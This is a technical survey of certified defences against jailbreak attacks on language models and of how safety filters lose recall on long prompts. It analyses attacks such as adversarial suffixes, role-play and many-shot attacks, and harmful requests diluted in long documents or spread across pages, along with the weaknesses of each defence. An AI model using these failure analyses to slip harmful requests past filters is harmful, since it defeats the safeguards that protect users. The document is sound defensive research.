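Swaps have a weakness of their own, which is that the result depends heavily on k.

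| k | 200 characters: α | Defence succeeds | 2,000 characters: α | Defence succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.87 | 99.9% | 0.79 | 99.2% |
| 10 | 0.57 | 79% | 0.54 | 71% |
| 12 | 0.23 | 5% | 0.28 | 12% |

When swaps average 10 hits, they reliably stop a suffix that breaks after 8 changes but usually let through one that survives 11. A defender who doesn't know k can't tell which row applies. Robey and colleagues calculated their guarantees for k = 2, 5 and 8, which they chose as examples.

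The attacker chooses the suffix, which determines k. No test could confirm the assumption for a given suffix, because there are about 10³³ ways to change exactly ten of 100 characters. Erase-and-check's certificate doesn't depend on any such assumption.

The formula also assumes that the chatbot will refuse once the suffix is broken. That is reasonable for a bare request with a few typos, but these experiments did not test it for a 16-token request inside a long document.

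### When the attack fills the prompt

In a role-play or an invented scenario, the whole prompt may be the attack, in which case m_S equals m and every character SmoothLLM alters is part of the attack. SmoothLLM would then stop such prompts easily at any length if a few typos were enough to spoil them.

But a story usually still makes sense with a few typos. Suppose a 2,000-character role-play prompt keeps working until 300 characters have changed. With q at 10%, SmoothLLM changes at most 200, so no copy can reach the threshold. The sum for α starts at k = 300 and ends at M = 200, so it has no terms and α is zero. The vote formula then gives the defence a zero chance of success for any number of copies. Pratap and colleagues make the same argument, and in their tests, attacks of this kind succeeded 13.3% of the time on average without SmoothLLM and 15.2% with it.

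Raising q to 20% would allow 400 changes, enough to reach the threshold, but it would also put a wrong character in two out of three five-letter words. Robey and colleagues found that at this level Llama 2 often replied that the question made no sense. Their keyword judge counted these replies as jailbreaks because they contained no refusal phrase. As a result, with only a few copies, the measured attack success rate sometimes rose as q increased.

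Any text stops working as a jailbreak if enough of its characters change, so in a loose sense every attack is k-unstable for some k. The defence is useful only if it takes fewer changes to break the attack than to break harmless prompts. GCG attacks break after far fewer changes than harmless prompts do, but a natural-language attack is about as robust as any other English text.

### Allowing for suffixes that survive

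*Towards Realistic Guarantees*, from November 2025, tests whether real attacks have the sharp threshold that k-instability assumes. It took GCG and PAIR prompts for 500 AdvBench requests, changed increasing numbers of characters and measured how often the attacks still worked on Llama 2 and Vicuna. The success rate fell quickly at first and then levelled off above zero, following a curve of the form

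attack success after i changes ≈ a × e^(−bi) + c

The paper explains the curve by assuming that a few characters are critical to each attack. If every change has the same independent chance p of altering a critical character, the attack still works after i changes with probability (1 − p)^i, which decays exponentially as i grows. The constant c is the success rate that remains however many characters change.

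For GCG on Llama 2 with swaps, the fitted values were a = 0.292, b = 0.376 and c = 0.013, which gives a p of about 31% per swap. With patches, they were a = 0.165, b = 0.112 and c = 0.043, which gives a p of about 11% per character. One likely reason p is lower for patches is that neighbouring characters often belong to the same token, so a patch damages fewer tokens than the same number of scattered swaps.

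PAIR's success fell more slowly and levelled off higher, as one would expect of an attack that depends on meaning.

The paper therefore replaces k-instability with a weaker condition. A suffix is (k, ε)-unstable if the attack succeeds with probability at most ε once at least k of its characters have changed. Setting ε to zero means that no such attack ever survives, as in the original certificate. The lower bound on α becomes

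α ≥ (1 − ε) × Pr[X ≥ k]

and the vote formula stays the same.

In the paper's example, the limit ε is set at 5%. The swap curve for Llama 2 drops below 5% at six changes, so k is 6. With a 240-character prompt, a 100-character suffix and q at 10%, each copy has a 97.8% chance of at least six changes in the suffix, which makes α at least 0.93. The paper recommends ten copies to reach a 95% chance of success, but by its own formula two would be enough, and ten would give a chance of more than 99.99%.

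With swaps, the bound stays high in longer prompts, and α is still at least 0.90 when the same suffix is in a 2,000-character prompt. With patches, the fitted curve doesn't fall below 5% until 28 characters have changed, but the patch in the 240-character prompt is only 24 characters wide, so no certificate with an ε of 5% is possible for that prompt.

A second bound in the paper, described as tighter, is much less safe to rely on. It also counts copies with fewer than k changes, and uses the fitted curve to estimate how many of them defeat the attack. For patches, the curve gives an attack success rate of 21% when nothing in the suffix has changed, so the bound treats 79% of untouched copies as successful defences. That may be a fair average if many of the 500 suffixes never worked, but an untouched copy of a suffix that does work still jailbreaks the model.

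This error is serious for long prompts. In the 2,000-character example, 94% of patches miss the suffix. With the paper's values of k = 10 and ε = 0.10 for patches, the tighter bound gives an α of about 0.80 and a 99% chance that the vote succeeds. The cautious bound gives an α of 0.045, at which the vote almost always fails. The paper also counts two patch positions for each partial overlap, but a suffix at the end of a prompt has only one because a patch can't run past the end.

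Even with swaps, a survival rate averaged over many suffixes is ambiguous. A measured rate of 5% could mean that every suffix survives 5% of the time, in which case a vote over ten copies stops nearly all of them. It could also mean that 5% of suffixes survive every time, in which case a vote doesn't stop those suffixes, and an attacker who finds one can keep using it. The definition of ε applies to a single suffix, but the fitted curves pool hundreds, so they can't show which case holds.

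The paper advises defenders to fit new curves for each model and attack, since its own curves come from two models with 7 billion parameters. The new curves would give a realistic estimate of how SmoothLLM performs against known attacks, but a guarantee against unknown attacks cannot assume anything about how easily perturbation breaks a suffix.

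## How many changed tokens can be certified as prompts grow?

SmoothLLM's certificate depends on k-instability, which *Towards Realistic Guarantees* describes as rarely true in practice. The certificate for erase-and-check depends on where the attacker adds text. Pratap and colleagues point out that these certificates guarantee nothing when an attack doesn't fit their conditions. Other certificates assume only a limit on how many tokens an attack changes. The largest number of changed tokens that such a certificate covers is its certified radius, r.

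### The masking bound

The defender makes many copies of a prompt and, in each copy, blanks out each token with probability β, the mask rate. A safety filter labels each copy. The share of copies it flags is the prompt's score, and the defender blocks the prompt if the score reaches a threshold.

Suppose an attacker replaces r tokens of a harmful prompt. The blanks cover all r of them with probability β^r, and such a copy looks exactly as it would have without the attack, so the filter gives it the same label. In the other copies, at least one replaced token is visible. At worst, the filter would have flagged all of those copies before the attack and now flags none of them. Therefore

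score after the attack ≥ score before − (1 − β^r)

The attacker may choose any r tokens and any replacements, fluent or not.

With a score of 0.99 before the attack and a threshold of 0.5, the score can fall by at most 0.49 and still meet the threshold, so β^r must be at least 0.51. A mask rate of 0.9 certifies six tokens, because 0.9^6 is 0.53 and 0.9^7 is 0.48. Certifying 20 tokens requires a mask rate of about 0.967.

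| Mask rate | Tokens certified | Average tokens left of a 16-token request | Copies with none of the request left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | 4.8 | 0.3% |
| 0.8 | 3 | 3.2 | 3% |
| 0.9 | 6 | 1.6 | 19% |
| 0.967 | 20 | 0.5 | 58% |

The bound doesn't depend on the prompt's length, so a 6,000-token prompt gets the same radius as a 36-token prompt with the same score. But a short request has trouble reaching a high score. At a mask rate of 0.967, 58% of the copies contain nothing of the 16-token request. If the filter flags those copies, it will also flag harmless prompts, and if it doesn't, the score is at most 0.42, which is below the threshold even without an attack. Even at a mask rate of 0.9, the score can't exceed 0.81, so a request this short can't reach the 0.99 in the example.

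This puts a ceiling on the radius. Say the request has m tokens and the filter is so good that seeing any one of them is enough. The score before the attack is then at most 1 − β^m, and the guaranteed score after r changes is at most

β^r − β^m

For a 16-token request and a threshold of 0.5, the filter can certify at most three changed tokens at any mask rate. For longer requests, the maximum is a little over a fifth of the request's tokens, so certifying against 20 changes requires about 90 tokens of harmful text. Surrounding the request with a harmless document doesn't raise the maximum, because the document contains nothing harmful for the filter to recognise.

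### Added tokens and longer texts

The idea comes from image recognition. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, hid random pixels and certified classifications against a median of 8 changed pixels on handwritten digits and 16 on photographs. Zeng (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, applied it to text and certified over half of a set of news items against any five-word change. *MaskPure* (2024) tested the same method at several mask rates. Certifying a median of five changed words required hiding 90% of the text, while hiding 40% certified one.

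Masking certificates cover replaced tokens but not added ones, which is a serious gap because the usual attack adds a suffix. If an attacker inserts one word at the start of a prompt, every later word shifts by one position, so a position-by-position comparison counts nearly every word as changed.

Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, closed it by deleting random tokens instead of blanking them. A deletion leaves no trace of where it happened, so if the random deletions remove everything the attacker added, what remains could equally have come from the original prompt. They proved the same bound as for masking, with the deletion rate in place of β, for any mixture of r replacements, insertions and deletions. When the attacker only adds tokens, their result simplifies to

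score after the attack ≥ score before × β^r

Covering a 20-token suffix at a threshold of 0.5 still requires a deletion rate of almost 0.967. Erase-and-check avoids this because it blocks a prompt after a single flag.

Huang and colleagues tested their method on malware detection, where inputs are very long. With 99.5% of each file's bytes deleted, the detector classified 96.5% of files correctly, compared with 98.9% without the defence. The median certified radius was 137 bytes, close to the maximum of 138 that the bound allows for a file of any size at that deletion rate and an even threshold. But 137 bytes was only about 0.06% of a typical file. Long files helped because the detector could still recognise malware from the 0.5% of bytes that remained, so the deletion rate could be very high.

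Ordinary text is less forgiving. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, used random deletion on five collections of texts.

| Texts | Average length in words | Deletion rate | Median certified radius in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| News items, by topic | 38 | 80% | 2 |
| Film reviews, by sentiment | 231 | 90% | 2 |
| Emails, spam or not | 228 | 90% | 6 |
| Unreliable news (LUN) | 270 | 90% | 6 |
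| Satirical news | 385 | 95% | 8 |

The longest texts were ten times as long as the shortest and had a certified radius four times as large. Length isn't the only factor, though. The film reviews and emails were almost equally long, but the emails reached a radius of six words, the maximum at a 90% deletion rate, while the reviews reached two. A single "not" can reverse the meaning of a review, whereas signs of spam tend to recur throughout an email. A 16-token harmful request inside a long document is more like the review, because a few words determine how the whole text should be classified.

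### The knapsack calculation

Chen and colleagues worked out the best guarantee possible from the score alone. They treated the calculation as a knapsack problem, which involves choosing items with different weights and values for a bag of limited capacity.

Each possible noised copy of the prompt has a weight, which is the probability that noising the original prompt produces it, and a value, which is the same probability for the attacked prompt. The defender knows the total weight of the copies that the filter flags, which is the original score, but not which copies they are. In the worst case, the filter flags copies that are likely to come from the original prompt and unlikely to come from the attacked one. The calculation therefore sorts the copies by value divided by weight and takes the lowest first, until their weights add up to the original score. The total value of those copies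 is the guaranteed minimum score after the attack.

With masking, there are only two kinds of copies to sort. If any changed position is visible, the copy can't come from both prompts, so its value is zero. These copies have total weight 1 − β^r. If all the changed positions are blank, the copy is equally likely to come from either prompt. Taking the zero-value copies first gives the masking bound again, so that bound can't be improved without knowing more about the filter.

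The calculation also works for other kinds of noise, such as replacing tokens with random ones from the vocabulary. At the same score, random replacement gives a radius at least as large as masking does, unless the noise rate is close to 100%. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the radius is rarely larger, and in 12 comparisons it was larger only once, by one token.

### A radius of two tokens

Chen and colleagues certified filters built from four chatbots, using 50 AdvBench requests and changing 10% of the tokens at random. A separate language model repaired each altered copy before it went to the filter, much as Lin and colleagues' Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing repairs disrupted prompts.

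| Filter | Average radius, masking | Average radius, random replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.92 | 1.86 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.82 | 1.54 |
| GPT-4o | 2.00 | 2.02 |

Even these small radii depend on a threshold of 0.000046, which means the defence blocks a prompt if the filter flags about one in 22,000 copies. At a threshold of 0.1 or 0.5, the average radius fell to zero. This is because, under the masking bound with a mask rate of 0.1, one changed token can lower even a perfect score to 0.1, and two can lower it to 0.01.

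To choose the threshold, Chen and colleagues ran the filter on 100,000 noised copies of each harmless prompt in a set. When it flagged none of a prompt's copies, they could be 99% confident that its true flag rate for that prompt was below 0.000046, or about 1 in 22,000. They caution that this doesn't independently measure false alarms, because they used the same prompts to set the threshold. A long prompt about security or medicine could easily have a flag rate of 1 in 22,000.

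A defender also needs tens of thousands of filter calls to tell whether a prompt's score is above or below a threshold this low, while suffix-mode erase-and-check needs 21 calls to cover 20 added tokens. Chen and colleagues used a million copies per request, and computing the full set of certificates took about two weeks on eight H800 GPUs.

The average of 6.41 tokens for the Llama-3-8B filter comes from a more restricted setting. The defence left the first 10 tokens of each request unchanged, appended 20 repetitions of a padding string, and randomly replaced 25% of the tokens after the first 10. The certificate covers replacements in that region, so 6.41 isn't the length of a suffix the defence can stop. The unchanged opening also contains more than half of an average AdvBench request, which makes filtering much easier.

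In this setting, a 50% noise rate raised the average certified radius to 11.47, and a 100% rate made it infinite because the filter then classifies every prompt by its first 10 tokens. Chen and colleagues warn against seeing this as success, because a filter with an infinite radius would block a request even if the added text had made it harmless.

Attacks can't establish how far the true protection extends beyond what is certified. Chen and colleagues' strongest attack used a 20-token suffix tuned against the complete defence, but three chatbots protected by masking or random replacement still refused 80% to 88% of the time. They think these rates are too optimistic, because random noise makes it hard for an automatic search to find the suffixes that would work. For example, they report that their masking filter labels a bomb-making request safe when the suffix is a plain instruction not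 to answer.

### Repeating the request

Changing a few words can make a harmful request harmless, and a filter should then let it through. To estimate how many changes this takes, Chen and colleagues marked the smallest set of tokens that each request's harmful meaning depends on. If a request needs both a harmful action and a target, the set has two tokens, and the request is certain to stay harmful after one change but not after two. This limit averaged 2.12 changed tokens, so the GPT-4o filter's 2.02 is close to the maximum.

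When GPT-4o repaired the masked copies for the Llama 3 filter, the average radius rose to 2.76, which is above the ceiling. This is a warning sign because GPT-4o can guess a missing harmful word from its context, so the filter may flag a request even after someone has removed the harmful part.

To test longer prompts, Chen and colleagues repeated each request up to five times. They also calculated a lower ceiling that allows for the noise. If a request has K critical tokens, the noise affects all of them in a fraction β^K of the copies. Assuming the filter finds nothing harmful in those copies, the score can't exceed 1 − β^K, and the knapsack calculation turns this into a maximum radius. The results below are for 25% noise.

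| Times the request appears | Certified, masking | Certified, random replacement | Ceiling allowing for noise | Ceiling from annotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.44 | 1.06 | 2.10 | 2.12 |
| 2 | 4.20 | 3.26 | 4.54 | 5.24 |
| 3 | 5.90 | 5.34 | 6.16 | 8.36 |
| 5 | 6.84 | 6.62 | 7.96 | 14.60 |

The certified radius grew with prompt length, but the gap between the two ceilings widened from 0.02 to 6.64 tokens. The fixed noise rate and threshold explain this better than Chen and colleagues do. With 25% masking and a threshold of 0.000046, the bound can't certify more than seven tokens at any length, since 0.25^8 is below the threshold. With 10% masking the maximum is four, and the measured average levelled off just below that. Chen and colleagues' explanation is that noise is more likely to remove necessary information from a longer request, but their formula implies the opposite, because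 the chance of losing every critical token falls as the request is repeated.

A higher mask rate would raise that maximum. At 50%, the same formulas give a maximum of about 13 tokens for five repetitions, close to the annotated 14.60, but nobody has tested whether a filter could reach that maximum. Repetition allows a higher mask rate because each critical word has several chances to stay unmasked.

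Chen and colleagues caution that their repeated requests don't show how certificates behave on natural long prompts. Five repetitions of an average request total only about 80 tokens, all from a harmful request. The annotated ceiling also grows only because they multiplied the number of critical tokens by the number of repetitions. A real 6,000-token prompt with one harmful sentence would still have about three critical tokens.

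Their certificates don't cover long handwritten attacks either, and noise can make such attacks more effective. One such attack puts examples of answered harmful requests before the attacker's own request. Vicuna refused 66% of these prompts without a defence, but only 30% with masking and 16% with random replacement.

Chen and colleagues suggest that counting changed tokens may be the wrong way to measure distance in language, because one word can matter more than a hundred others. *Beyond Red-Teaming* instead certifies regions of meaning, and it found gaps in every classifier it tested.

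### Keeping a fixed number of tokens

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence called Certified Semantic Smoothing. It makes many copies of the prompt, each with the system prompt and chat formatting intact but only a random h of the user's n tokens visible to the model. The visible tokens keep their original positions, so words that were far apart don't end up next to each other. The model classifies each copy, and the majority result determines whether the prompt is judged harmful. If the majority isn't statistically clear, the defence gives no verdict.

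If an attacker has replaced r tokens, the chance that a copy contains none of them is

C(n − r, h) / C(n, h)

where C again counts combinations. With h at 40 and 20 changed tokens, the chance is about 0.12 in a 400-token prompt and 0.82 in a 4,000-token prompt.

Every copy that contains a changed token could switch sides, which takes a vote from the correct label and gives one to the wrong label. The original lead, as a share of all votes, must therefore exceed

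2 × (1 − the chance of avoiding every changed token)

A lead can't be larger than 1, so the chance must be above one half even if the original vote was unanimous. The 400-token prompt can be certified for at most six changes and the 4,000-token prompt for at most 68, so only the longer prompt can get a certificate for 20.

This is one of the few cases where a longer prompt makes a guarantee easier. With h fixed, the maximum radius is about 0.69 × n/h, so it grows in proportion to the prompt's length. But in the 4,000-token prompt, the classifier sees only 1% of the text in each copy. If the harm is in a single 16-token request, about 85% of the copies contain none of it, and the vote will be "harmless" even without an attack. The method could work on a long prompt only if 40 scattered tokens are enough to reveal the harm.

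In their experiments, Cheng and colleagues kept a fixed share of the tokens instead of a fixed number, so this advantage disappears. With a fixed share, n/h is constant and the maximum radius hardly changes with prompt length.

### Training on fragments

Chatbots learn from complete text, and Cheng and colleagues found that they become unreliable when many words are missing. Their remedy, Noise-Augmented Alignment Tuning, fine-tunes the model on prompts with a random share of the tokens hidden, so that it learns to give each fragment the safety label or refusal that the whole prompt should get. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B this way for three passes through the data, using 80% of AdvBench's 520 requests and keeping the rest for testing.

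Kumar and colleagues did the opposite with DistilBERT, cutting up only the harmless prompts. Training a model to treat fragments of harmful requests as harmful should raise the score on harmful prompts, but it could also teach the model to flag innocent phrases that often appear in AdvBench. Cheng and colleagues didn't report how often the trained model wrongly refused harmless requests.

They tested three attacks, including TAP, in which a language model writes and refines the prompts.

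| Defence on Llama 3 | GCG success | TAP success | AutoDAN success | Accuracy on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.2% | 68.9% | 72.1% | 96.5% |
| SmoothLLM | 3.5% | 4.1% | 8.2% | 74.3% |
| Certified Semantic Smoothing, 70% kept | 1.2% | 0.8% | 1.5% | 94.1% |
| Certified Semantic Smoothing, 50% kept | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.6% | 86.5% |

These results against attacks are excellent, and they don't depend on the certificate. The loss on harmless prompts is harder to judge. Cheng and colleagues say they measured it with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but another table gives an MMLU accuracy of 67.9% with 70% of the tokens kept, not 94.1%. The two tables also give different times, 1.95 seconds and 98 milliseconds.

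### Certificates that the proof doesn't support

A more serious problem with the certified radii is that the paper's main theorem, as printed, requires too small a lead. The printed condition is a lead of more than 1 − 2ρ, where ρ is the chance of avoiding every changed token, but the paper's proof gives 2(1 − ρ), the stricter condition given above. The separate proof in *CERT-ED* leads to the same stricter condition for random deletion. The paper's algorithm also uses the condition as printed.

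| Share of tokens kept | Median radius reported | Most the proof allows | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 6 | 34.2% |
| 30% | 21 | 1 | 56.1% |
| 50% | 15 | 0 | 65.8% |
| 70% | 8 | 0 | 67.9% |
| 90% | 1 | 0 | 68.3% |

Keeping 70% of the tokens can't certify anything, because a single changed token appears in 70% of the copies. That is enough to reverse the vote if the token changes the model's output in those copies. Cheng and colleagues nevertheless call 70% the "sweet spot" and report that 73.5% of test prompts have a certificate for five changed tokens.

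The printed formula can't explain all the figures either. With 70% kept and the paper's 100,000 copies per prompt, it allows a radius of at most seven tokens, but the reported average against GCG is 14.6. At the other end of the table, the median radius of 28 exceeds the length of most AdvBench requests. Zeng's method has a median radius of five words on news items when it also leaves 10% of the text visible, which is consistent with the correct bound.

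The paper also misreports SmoothLLM's results from its own tables in two places, and both mistakes make this rival defence look worse. It gives a certified accuracy of 4.2% and a radius of 2.10 tokens, but in the table 4.2 is the radius, 2.10 is the running time in seconds, and the certified accuracy is 62.1%. Elsewhere, it gives 37.8% as the result for one changed token, but that is the result for three. The result for one was 72.1%.

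With the correct condition, a defence that keeps 10% of the tokens could still certify up to six changed tokens, but accuracy on MMLU falls to 34.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A defender could avoid that loss by answering from the full prompt and using the fragments only to decide whether to block it.

All the safety tests used requests from AdvBench and JailbreakBench, a collection of 100 harmful behaviours. Cheng and colleagues describe the held-out AdvBench requests as unfamiliar data, which is doubtful because AdvBench is so repetitive. They tested no long prompts, so it is unknown whether their training would help a model recognise harm from 40 words of a 4,000-word prompt.

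## Do safety filters still recognise harm in long texts?

Erase-and-check depends on how well its filter recognises harm, and Kumar and colleagues measured their filters on requests of a sentence or two. A long request, such as a report with one harmful instruction in it, is harder to classify, and every harmful request the filter misses lowers the certified rate.

### Harmful passages in harmless text

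In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) measured how much surrounding text affects the labels that safety filters give a passage. They inserted harmful and harmless passages from 17 safety test collections into English Wikipedia text, each at the start, at the end or at one of three points between. The finished texts ranged from about 250 to 32,000 words. A reliable filter would give a passage the same label however much Wikipedia text surrounded it.

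The paper tested 13 open models with 4 to 20 billion parameters. It counted them as 15 filters because two have both a strict and a loose setting. With the strict settings, average recall (the share of harmful samples a filter catches) fell from 76% to 25% as the texts got longer.

| Filter | 250 words | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 13 models | 76% | 64% | 45% | 33% | 25% |
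| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard | 84% | 82% | 81% | 79% | 69% |
| PolyGuard | 92% | 89% | 87% | 74% | 50% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66% | 38% | 26% | 16% | 15% |
| WildGuard | 86% | 76% | 14% | 2% | 0.1% |

The average request in the OpenRouter traffic is about 6,000 tokens, or roughly 4,500 words. At 4,000 words, the average filter missed more than half of the harmful passages. Erase-and-check with such a filter would have a certified rate of about 45% on requests like these. The choice of filter matters a lot, though, since GPT-OSS-SafeGuard lost only three points between 250 and 4,000 words.

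The 15 filters did not become much more likely to flag harmless texts as texts got longer. The share of harmless texts labelled correctly changed by only 1.3 points on average between the shortest and longest texts. At 32,000 words, the strict settings flagged 25% of the harmful texts and 14% of the harmless ones, a small difference. Some of that 14% comes from garbled answers, which count as errors in the scoring. WildGuard gave no usable answer for 40% of the longest texts.

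The filters also caught more passages at the start or end of a text than in the middle, and for prompts this gap grew from 7 points at 250 words to 31 points at 16,000. Because Wikipedia is an unusual kind of filler, Chen, Wu and Hu repeated the test on six of the filters, replacing it with real conversations, computer code and Chinese text. Recall still fell by 33 to 41 points between the shortest and longest texts.

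### Separating dilution from length

A filter might miss harm in a longer text because the harmful passage makes up a smaller share of it, or because the filter works less well on long inputs of any kind. Chen, Wu and Hu separated these effects with a second set of texts, in which they repeated the harmful passage until it filled the whole text. These texts reach the same lengths but are entirely harmful.

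Recall on the repeated passages fell from 85% to 68%, compared with a drop of 51 points when Wikipedia text filled the space. Length alone therefore seems to account for about a third of the 51-point loss, and dilution for the rest. Repetition probably makes the effect of length look too small, because a filter that misses one copy can still detect another. Even so, dilution is clearly the larger problem. Recall was 74% when the harmful passage made up at least half of a prompt and 32% when it made up less than 0.5%. A 16-token request makes up 0.3% of a 6,000-token prompt.

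The likely mechanism is attention, the weights that determine how much each token contributes to a model's next calculation. These weights add up to one, so every extra token takes a little from the others. Chen, Wu and Hu measured how much attention six of the filters gave the harmful passage when producing their labels. It fell only by a factor of three to five as the texts became 128 times as long, so the filters were still concentrating on the passage, but not strongly enough. The gap between the scores for "unsafe" and "safe" also shrank. Neither change appeared with repeated passages.

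These measurements show only that attention and recall fall together, so Chen, Wu and Hu also let the six filters read only the harmful passage and their own instructions. Average recall on texts of 8,000 to 32,000 words rose from 48% to 70%. When they left an equal amount of random Wikipedia text visible instead of the harmful passage, the filters still flagged 24% of the samples, so some of the recall on long texts may be due to chance.

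### Checking the text in chunks

If dilution is the main problem, checking smaller pieces should help. Chen, Wu and Hu divide a text into chunks of 64, 128, 256 or 512 words, run the filter on each one, and flag the text if any chunk is flagged. Their software first runs the filter on the whole text. If the text isn't flagged, the software uses the chunk size that worked best for texts of that length, with separate settings for prompts and chatbot answers.

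They tested this on their own texts and on four other collections. The F1 scores below are on a scale from 0 to 100, and all figures are averages across six filters.

| Test | Measure | Filter alone | With chunks | With sharpened attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages in Wikipedia text | F1 | 64.9 | 82.0 | 76.4 |
| Many-shot attacks | Recall | 73.6% | 100% | 79.8% |
| Requests inside long harmless text | Recall | 65.0% | 81.3% | 75.2% |
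| Long answers, first collection | F1 | 51.8 | 78.5 | 71.4 |
| Long answers, second collection | F1 | 53.6 | 76.0 | 68.8 |

Chunking raised the average of the five results by 22 points. A single fixed setting raised it by 20, so nearly all of the gain came from chunking itself. Two of Nvidia's Nemotron filters gained 40 points each, while PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard, which already coped better with long texts, gained less than two.

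The perfect score on many-shot attacks is less impressive than it looks, because these attacks consist largely of answered harmful requests, so most chunks contain something harmful. The test also had no harmless prompts, so it could not measure how often a filter wrongly flags them.

Chunking adds a moderate amount of computation. It processes 1.4 times as many tokens as a single run for the shortest texts and 2.9 times as many for the longest. Because each chunk contains only part of the text, this is far less than erase-and-check needs when it runs the filter on thousands of nearly complete copies. Smaller filters could reduce the computation further. In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) describe a 0.3-billion-parameter filter that comes within 1.7 F1 points of the best larger filter on ordinary prompts and processes up to 16 times as many texts per second. They tested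 it on standard safety benchmarks, so its accuracy on chunks of long documents is unknown.

False alarms are the more serious drawback of chunking. On the Wikipedia texts, chunking raised the false-alarm rate from 17% to 29%, even when the chunk size was chosen by text length. With 64-word chunks throughout, the rate was 22% for 4 chunks, 44% for 64 chunks and 75% for 512 chunks. If errors on different chunks were independent, the 44% rate for 64 chunks would imply 99% for 512, so the errors overlap, as they do in erase-and-check. Even so, a filter that blocks three-quarters of long harmless documents is useless. Chunks of 512 words lowered the rate for the longest texts to 35%, but increased dilution within each chunk.

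Real documents could easily produce more false alarms than these tests did, because a company's users won't screen their documents first. Before building the texts, Chen, Wu and Hu ran a set of filters over the Wikipedia extracts and discarded any extract that even one filter flagged. This was a sensible way to make sure the filler was harmless, but it also removed much of the text that causes false alarms, such as articles about weapons, crimes or drugs.

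### Harm that no single chunk contains

Chunking works if at least one chunk looks harmful by itself. A chunk boundary can split a request in two, which happens about 9% of the time for a 12-word request placed at random in a text cut into 128-word chunks. Overlapping the chunks by at least 11 words solves this, because one chunk will always contain the whole request.

Overlapping windows do not help when the evidence is spread more widely. *Prompt Overflow* (2026) points out that checking a prompt window by window depends on finding strong enough evidence inside a single window, whatever the window length. A document might describe a substance on one page and ask on another how to release it in a crowd, and neither page would be alarming on its own. Chen, Wu and Hu inserted each harmful passage whole, so their results don't cover this case. Their software also runs the filter on the whole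 text, which might catch a connection between two pages, but dilution weakens that check.

Splitting the prompt into chunks would also limit how many words erase-and-check has to delete. If the chunks are counted from the beginning of the prompt, a suffix can't alter any complete chunk before it, so a harmful request in one of those chunks gets the same label with or without the suffix. Deletions are needed only when the suffix begins in the same chunk as the request, and they never have to go past the start of that chunk. With 128-word chunks, 127 deletions would be enough for a suffix of any length, provided the whole request is in one chunk and the filter recognises it there.

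The defender doesn't know which chunk that is, so every chunk needs the same treatment. A 6,000-word prompt would take about 6,000 short filter calls and would probably raise far too many false alarms. Nobody has tested this combination, but it shows that the maximum erase length need not grow with the attack if the filter can judge a small piece of text on its own.

### Sharpening attention

Chen, Wu and Hu also tried to strengthen a filter's attention to harmful text without dividing the text up. A language model has hundreds of attention heads, each of which calculates its own set of weights for the tokens. In each filter, a few heads gave harmful passages much more weight per token than the surrounding text, and mostly the same heads did so at every text length. In a long text, however, the total weight on thousands of harmless tokens far exceeded the weight on the harmful passage.

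A head turns scores into weights with the softmax function, which makes each weight proportional to the exponential of its score. Sharpening divides the scores by a number τ below 1:

weight of token j ∝ exp(scoreⱼ / τ)

With τ at 0.5, this sharpening squares the ratio between any two weights. Suppose a head gives each of 16 harmful tokens ten times the weight of each of 5,984 harmless ones. Together, the harmful tokens then receive 2.6% of the total weight. After sharpening, each has a hundred times the weight of a harmless token, and together they receive 21%.

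Chen, Wu and Hu sharpen only the most selective 1%, 5% or 10% of heads. This raised the average of the five results by 13 points, compared with 22 for chunking. It caused fewer false alarms, wrongly flagging 22% of the Wikipedia texts instead of 29%. The software processes 1.5 to 1.8 times as many tokens as a single run because it first runs the filter normally. Like GradEC, sharpening needs access to the filter's internal calculations.

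Sharpening keeps the whole text together, so in principle it could help with harm spread over several pages. The test passages were again all in one piece, so there is no evidence either way. Sharpening helped less than chunking on very long texts. At 32,000 words, the best fixed sharpening setting raised the F1 score from 40 to 56, while the best chunk size raised it to 78.

### Comparing a prompt with stored examples

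A filter doesn't have to be a separate language model. kNNGuard, from 2026, compares a new prompt with 50 allowed and 50 forbidden examples. A language model reads the prompt once, and at nine of its layers the software records the internal state at the last token as a long list of numbers. At each layer, the 13 most similar examples vote on whether the prompt is harmful, with closer examples counting for more. A separate small model also turns the text into a list of numbers, which is used for a similar vote, and the software combines the two scores. A defender can change the safety policy just by changing the examples.

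*Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (Ronchetti, 2026) tests kNNGuard on prompts longer than the short ones it was designed for. It uses AUROC, the probability that a random harmful prompt gets a higher score than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. With scores based on the models' internal states, the average AUROC across two small models fell from 0.742 on prompts of up to 256 tokens to 0.554 on prompts of more than 1,000.

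Ronchetti identifies three causes. Internal states change with the length of the text, so a long prompt's states don't resemble those of any of the short examples, harmful or harmless. The separate text model reads only the first 256 tokens. And a single state at the last token represents thousands of tokens, which dilutes a harmful passage just as averaging does.

The first remedy added a second set of 100 examples, all longer than 512 tokens, for prompts over 256 tokens. This raised the AUROC of the internal states on long prompts from 0.554 to 0.722 with no extra running time. Recording the state at every 256th token and averaging the two highest scores raised the AUROC to 0.828. This takes no extra passes because the language model already calculates these states as it processes the prompt.

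Reading more of the prompt didn't always help. The best combined score, 0.886, came from using the longer examples while the separate text model still read only the first 256 tokens. Replacing that model with one that could read the whole prompt lowered the score to 0.828. This is because the long harmful prompts in this collection were harmful throughout, and their first, middle and last sections were about equally easy to recognise. They are therefore a poor test of whether kNNGuard can find one harmful sentence in a long document.

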